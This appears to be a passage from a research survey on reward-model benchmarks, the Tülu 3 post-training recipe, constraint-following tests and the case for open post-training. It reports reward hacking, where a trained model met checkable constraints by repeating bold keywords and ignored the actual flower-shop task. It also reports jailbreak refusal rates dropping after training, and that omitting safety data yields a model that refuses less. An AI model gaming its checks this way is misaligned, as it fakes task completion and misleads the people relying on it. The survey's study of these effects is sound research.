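| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu, with labels reversed | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score barely improved the policy, while one that scored 23 points lower improved it by six points. The benchmark identifies very bad reward models, such as the one trained on reversed labels. But among reward models built on Tülu and trained on Tülu's data, increases in score above about 50 made almost no difference to the policy.

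The main problem was a mismatch between the reward model and the policy. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tülu 3 8B share a base model, but their different post-training was enough to spoil the PPO results. Performance fell less when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. The experiment doesn't establish why shared lineage matters so much. One plausible reason is that the benchmark's answers come from many models, whereas in PPO the reward model ranks similar answers from a single policy that keeps changing.

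Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gap between two scores. Suppose two reward models have perfect accuracy, but one scores the right answer 0.01 above the wrong one and the other scores it 1 above. Suppose also that the reference model gives each answer a probability of one half. With $\beta = 0.05$, the value used in these PPO runs, the best policy gives the right answer a probability of 55 percent under the first reward model and almost 100 percent under the second. Malik and colleagues cite a finding by Noam Razin and others that this spread in scores affects training.

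A reward model with high average accuracy can also have a weakness that the policy learns to exploit. In Frick and colleagues' experiment, a reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories predicted user ratings better than its average accuracy did.

Malik and colleagues therefore accept much of the criticism of RewardBench. They describe accuracy as necessary but not sufficient for good RLHF, and advise developers to apply the recipe of a top-ranked reward model to their own policy rather than download the model. But they also show that rival benchmarks have the same problem. The Llama-based reward model at the top of the table scored highest of all 17 on PPE's checkable tasks, yet the policy trained with it was among the worst. They also object that PPE takes those tasks from benchmarks used to test finished policies, which could lead developers to tune reward models to those tests.

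### Saturation and the turn to written criteria

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, found another reason to distrust high scores on the first RewardBench. They compared 31 leading open reward models and found that those scoring above 90 didn't reliably do better on newer benchmarks than those scoring about 80. Sixteen of the top 20 models used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or very similar training data. Malik and colleagues had also found that the two RewardBench versions agreed less on outside models than on models the team had trained itself, which suggests that some developers had tuned their models to the first version.

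Better data still improved scores on RewardBench 2. Liu and colleagues used both people and language models to select 26 million preference pairs, and trained an ordinary Bradley-Terry model with 8 billion parameters on them. It scored 84.1, compared with 73.1 for an earlier Skywork model of the same size. An experimental version that also used discarded pairs with their labels reversed reached 86.5. The main model already scores 98.4 on Focus and 96.7 on Safety, so there is little room left to separate the best models in these domains. There is more room in precise instruction following, where it scores 66.

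In 2026 many researchers turned to generative reward models, which write out an evaluation before they give a verdict. Often they first write a rubric, a list of criteria for the particular prompt. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, combine a rubric with two other signals. A language model prepares the rubric before training starts, and another turns any exact requirements into code. A judge model then marks each criterion as met, partly met or not met, and separately rates the whole answer. With equal weights, the reward is

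$$R = \frac{s_{\text{rubric}} + s_{\text{code}} + s_{\text{overall}}}{3}$$

A prompt might ask a model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in under 50 words. A 60-word answer might score 0.9 on the rubric and 0.8 overall but 0 on the code check, for an average reward of 0.57. An equally good answer of 45 words would pass the code check and get 0.90. The reward therefore covers both ends of Pyatkin's spectrum.

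The method scored 85.1 on RewardBench 2, one point above the main Skywork model but below the experimental one. The same judge without the rubric and code scored 80.0. Online reinforcement learning with the method's reward raised four policies' average scores across five benchmarks by 4.7 to 8.7 points. Some 2026 results are not comparable with these. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for example, leaves out Ties because its judges have to pick a single best answer.

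A model can also learn to write rubrics. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, argue that a single score can't capture the many sides of quality in tasks such as creative writing. They alternate between training a judge and training a rubric writer, keeping one fixed while the other learns. The judge is rewarded for picking the answer the dataset marks as preferred, and the rubric writer is rewarded when its criteria lead the judge to that answer. Xu, Liu and colleagues report an average gain of 4.7 percent on reward-model benchmarks.

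A reward model's written evaluation may not be the real basis for its verdict, even if it looks easier to check than a bare score. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a generative reward model only on whether its final choice was right. Its accuracy on final choices rose from 72.8 to 74.9 percent, but its accuracy on individual criteria fell from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. They then added reference rubrics during training, along with a separate model that judged one criterion at a time without access to the final choice. Accuracy rose to 76.7 percent on final choices and 65.8 percent on individual criteria.

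Single-score reward models can still beat generative ones. On the first RewardBench, an older single-score Skywork model with 27 billion parameters scored 93.8, while Chen and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter generative model scored 87.2. The generative model did better on RM-Bench, which tests whether style distracts a reward model from content, scoring 75.7 to the Skywork model's 67.3. But the single-score model that Liu and colleagues trained on 26 million pairs scored 92.8 on that benchmark.

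## Open post-training: Tülu 3, rewards checked by programs, and the case for openness

Malik and colleagues could train the SFT version of Tülu 3 against 17 reward models because Ai2 had released that version along with the finished model. Most developers of downloadable models release less than Ai2. Developers of an open-weight model release the numbers that make up the trained network, so anyone can run it or train it further. Developers of a fully open model also release its training data, code and evaluations. In slides about the Swiss model Apertus, Schlag (2026) lists Apertus and Ai2's Olmo as fully open, and Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral as open-weight.

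Tülu 3 falls between the two. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) call their models fully open, and they released the data and code for every stage of post-training. Pyatkin is one of the seven core contributors. But the team started from Meta's Llama 3.1, which is only open-weight, so outsiders can inspect the post-training but not the earlier training.

### The Tülu 3 recipe

The team picked skills to improve, such as mathematics, coding, instruction following and safety, and chose benchmarks for each. It then gathered prompts from public datasets and had GPT-4o write more. To vary these, the team used about 250,000 short descriptions of people, such as a machine learning researcher, each time giving GPT-4o one description and asking for a problem from that person's perspective.

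A model that has seen the test questions gets a misleadingly high score, so the team looked for overlap between its training prompts and the benchmarks. It counted a test question as leaked if more than half of the question's tokens lay in runs of eight tokens that also appeared in a single training prompt. This catches a mathematics problem copied with different numbers, which a search for exact copies would miss. If a dataset overlapped with more than 2 percent of a benchmark's questions, the team dropped the dataset or removed the matching prompts. It removed 11 percent of the prompts in one mathematics dataset.

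SFT used about 939,000 prompts. The team kept existing answers written by people or leading models, and had GPT-4o write most of the others.

To build the preference data, the team sent each prompt to four models drawn at random from the pool of 22. GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average became the preferred one, and the team picked the rejected one at random from those with lower averages, so some pairs were close in score and others far apart. For some prompts, one answer came from Tülu's own SFT model, which improved the results. The final mixes had 271,409 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 334,302 for the 70-billion one, well below Lambert's later rough figure of a million.

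The team trained on these pairs with a variant of DPO that divides each answer's implicit reward by its length. Without this division, long answers would have more influence. If training makes every token 1 percent more likely, the logarithm in the implicit reward grows by about 1.0 for a 100-token answer but 0.2 for a 20-token one. In an early comparison, the variant averaged 57.3, ordinary DPO 55.2 and PPO 55.5. The variant had an advantage over ordinary DPO in this comparison, because the team tried six settings for it and only one for ordinary DPO. Compute also counted against PPO, which took 28 hours on two machines in a later test, while DPO took four hours on one.

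The last stage, RLVR, used about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems and half instructions with constraints a program can check. For school mathematics, a program compares the last number in the policy's answer with the known solution. A match earns 10 points and anything else earns 0, so a correct number reached by faulty reasoning gets the full reward. Using this reward alone worked better for school mathematics than adding a reward model's score to it.

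### What each stage added

The table follows the 8-billion-parameter model through the three stages. The last column shows Meta's own post-trained version of the same base model.

| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 benchmarks | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 | 62.9 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 | 83.4 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 | 42.5 |
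| Checkable instructions (IFEval) | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 80.6 |
| Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 | 24.2 |
| Coding (HumanEval) | 86.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 86.3 |
| Safety (six tests) | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | 75.2 |

DPO raised the average by four points and RLVR by less than half a point, though RLVR improved the skills it targeted. For the 70-billion-parameter model, RLVR left the average unchanged at 76.2. It helped the 405-billion-parameter model more, raising its score on competition mathematics from 59.9 to 67.3.

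These figures probably overstate the recipe's performance a little, because the team used the same benchmarks to choose its data and settings. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct has a higher average than Tülu 3 in the team's own results, at 66.5, although Lambert and colleagues write that Tülu 3 beats other open-weight models of its size.

The safety score fell at both later stages. Most of the drop came from jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request or try to talk the model out of refusing. On one set, Do-Anything-Now, the 8-billion-parameter model refused 88 percent of the time after SFT and 62 percent after the final stage. Its score on a test that mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous rose slightly, from 90 to 93. The RLVR prompts covered only mathematics and constraints, so RLVR never rewarded the model for refusing.

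Both Tülu models beat Meta's versions on overall safety, but the 70-billion-parameter Tülu refused 68 percent of the Do-Anything-Now prompts, compared with 80 percent for Meta's model.

### Testing models on constraints they haven't practised

Tülu 3's score of 82.4 on IFEval came partly from training on that test's own question types. IFEval has 25 kinds of constraint, such as a required number of paragraphs, and the team used them to write training prompts for all three stages. When the team left its GPT-4o-written prompts out of SFT, the model's IFEval score after SFT was 53.6 instead of 72.8.

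Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, set out to measure how well such practice carries over to new constraints. Their benchmark, IFBench, attaches 58 new kinds of constraint to user requests that nobody had released before, for a total of 300 prompts. One constraint is that no two consecutive words may share the same first letter. A simplified checking program needs only a few lines of Python:

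```python
def check(response):
    words = response.lower().split()
    return all(a[0] != b[0] for a, b in zip(words, words[1:]))
```

The program splits the response at the spaces and compares the first character of each word with that of the next. "Old cats nap" passes and "Cats can nap" fails. But if the response puts "Cats" in quotation marks, the word's first character is the quotation mark, so the program wrongly lets the response pass.

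Tülu 3 8B scored 28.9 on IFBench. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50, while models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80 on IFEval. These results date from mid-2025. Much stronger models have since replaced these models, so the results don't show how well the leading models of late 2026 follow new constraints.

Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval, meaning they learned its particular constraints better than the general skill of following instructions. The gap between scores on the two benchmarks doesn't prove this, because the team deliberately chose difficult constraints for IFBench. The team's training experiments are better evidence. Adding more of IFEval's constraints to the training data raised IFEval scores but affected IFBench scores much less. In another experiment, a model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested on limits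 of 1 to 20 did consistently worse than one trained on the same range as the test, because it had partly learned the numbers along with the rule.

The team therefore trains on varied constraints. It adds 29 new constraints to IFEval's 25, uses wider ranges of numbers, and puts up to five or six constraints in one prompt. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples 16 answers to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. For example, it reinforces an answer that meets three of four equally weighted constraints if the group averages two.

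This recipe raised the DPO version of Tülu 3 8B from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench. It's less clear how much of the gain on new constraints requires reinforcement learning. In a controlled comparison on the same prompts, GRPO beat DPO by ten points on IFEval but by only 1.3 on IFBench, or about four of its 300 prompts.

### Obeying the constraint and neglecting the task

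One training prompt was a problem about how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit. It also required at least 972 words, several highlighted passages, and keywords including "call", "shoulder" and "interview". An over-optimized model printed the keywords in bold repeatedly and never mentioned flowers or prices. The program checked only the constraints, so solving the problem did not increase the reward.

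The effect also appeared in broader tests. The model's score on AlpacaEval 2, which measures the quality of ordinary chat answers, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. When GPT-4.1 judged answers against the prompts without the constraints, it also rated the trained model's answers lower than the original model's. Some of that drop in ratings is unavoidable, since a good answer written under an odd constraint looks odd to a judge that hasn't been shown the constraint.

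As a remedy, the team brings back a reward model to check whether the answer addresses the task. If $V$ is the reward from the program and $S$ the reward model's score, the final reward is

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7 \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7 \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

The threshold of 7 is roughly the reward model's average score. If meeting the constraints earns 1 point, a real solution to the flower shop problem would get 2 points and the list of keywords would get 0.5.

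With this reward, the AlpacaEval 2 score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score was only 30. Pyatkin and colleagues call the loss in instruction following slight, yet most of the 19-point gain on new constraints disappeared. The model may also have had less training, since its reported scores are from step 1,100 and the team's runs typically lasted about 2,000 steps.

In Tülu 3, adding a reward model's score made the mathematics results worse. Mathematics likely differs from constraint following here because a correct final number is most of what a mathematics prompt asks for, whereas a constraint is only part of the request. *VerIF* (2025), which checks some constraints with code and others with a judge model, also supports combining the two. Removing the judge lowered the trained model's score on CFBench, another test of following constraints, from 72 to 59. Removing the code checks lowered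 its IFEval score from 84.5 to 76.2.

### The case for openness

People who work on open post-training often suggest that it makes AI safer or better aligned with what people want. Put together from several of their statements, the argument runs as follows:

1. Post-training shapes a model's behaviour and values. Course slides from the University of Washington (2026) describe it as giving models personalities and values.
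2. Leading developers disclose little about it. Lambert and colleagues call post-training data and recipes the least transparent part of building a model. They found that none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena in November 2024 had released its post-training data. Schlag writes that a few people author model behaviour behind closed doors.
3. Full release lets outsiders test what causes a behaviour. Lambert argues in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, a 2026 newsletter post about leaving the institute, that public recipes let many researchers ask very specific questions about training.
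4. Open post-training therefore serves alignment. Lambert comes closest to this conclusion, writing in the same post that an open ecosystem helps against concentrated power and a narrow view of frontier safety.

Pyatkin's own public statements are more limited. In her talk abstract, she says she applied her findings to Tülu and OLMo, and she describes an agenda of "responsible post-training" consisting of critical evaluation, broader generalization and more reliable models. She discussed open science on a podcast in September 2025, but the episode's description in Women in AI Research's *All Episodes* lists only the topics, not her views.

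Tülu 3 is good evidence that post-training shapes behaviour and that openness helps people study how. When the team left the safety data out of SFT, the 8-billion-parameter model's safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while most other scores barely changed. Outsiders can repeat that experiment or try others. They can also see that safety fell during DPO and RLVR, which they couldn't learn from the finished model alone. SFT, DPO and RLVR for the final 8-billion-parameter model together took just under 800 GPU-hours, and many university groups have access to that much compute. The reinforcement learning run for the 405-billion-parameter model took nearly 12,000.

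### Where the argument is weaker

With Olmo 3 and Apertus, researchers can check whether a behaviour came from the model's original training, because the developers also release the data from that stage. They can't do this with Tülu 3, which is built on Llama, because Llama's original training data isn't public. Olmo 3 uses Tülu 3's sequence of SFT, DPO and RLVR, while Apertus 1.5 uses the same three methods in a different order. Pyatkin and colleagues had also tried their constraint training on Olmo 3's predecessor, OLMo 2, raising its IFBench score from 16.7 to 44.6.

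The developers of Apertus also put some of the values they wanted into a charter. According to The Decoder's *Swiss AI Initiative introduces Apertus as a fully open language model*, the charter is based on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality and consensus-building, and the developers used a judge model to check answers on sensitive topics against it. Outsiders can read the charter and dispute it. But the article also reports that the 70-billion-parameter Apertus generally did worse than leading open-weight models.

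That gap matters if researchers want to learn about the most capable systems. At the start of 2025, Lambert was far more optimistic about open recipes than a year earlier (Interconnects, *The state of post-training 2025*, 2025). But in the farewell post, Lambert wrote that fully open recipes were about as far behind as they had ever been, and "falling further behind". In *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, Lambert and Timbers (2026) say that recipes had changed more in the past year than in the previous three. Some developers now train many specialist models, then use them to teach a single model by giving feedback on its answers.

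Lambert replies that open recipes are valuable as research infrastructure even when the models aren't the best, and that many graduate students already build on Olmo. His argument is convincing for questions that apply to both old and new recipes, such as whether training on mathematics weakens refusals, but less so for behaviour that appears only in larger models or with newer methods.

Open recipes also depend on closed models. GPT-4o wrote many of Tülu 3's prompts and answers and judged its preference pairs. Outsiders can read those judgments but can't find out why GPT-4o made them, so some of OpenAI's choices carry over into the open model. GPT-4o can be replaced as the judge. In a test on 10,000 prompts, models trained on its preferences averaged 57.3, and those trained on preferences from the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B averaged 57.2. But changing the judge doesn't replace the prompts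 and answers GPT-4o wrote, and Llama isn't fully open either.

The step from openness to alignment has the least evidence behind it. Only one of the 12 scores in Tülu 3's main average measures safety, and the benchmarks that the team held back for its final evaluation include no safety test. The largest gains after SFT were in chat and mathematics, while safety declined. Following instructions precisely is arguably part of doing what people want, but it counts as evidence of alignment only if the model still refuses when it should, because a model that follows instructions better can also follow harmful ones better.

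Full release can also help people who want to misuse a model. In *Elizabeth Seger on Open Source AI*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, the governance researcher discusses when the harms of releasing a frontier model's weights might outweigh the benefits. The episode also covers how open weights and code help safety research. Researchers can learn what makes a model refuse from the Tülu 3 experiment on safety data, but anyone else can also learn from it which data to leave out to get a model that refuses less and is otherwise about as capable.

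Tülu 3 probably added little risk. Llama's weights were already public, and the version of Tülu 3 without safety data scored about the same on safety as Meta's own Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (74.7 and 75.2). But this defence depends on open models being no more dangerous than what people can already download. It would weaken if fully open developers caught up with the frontier, as Lambert hopes they will.
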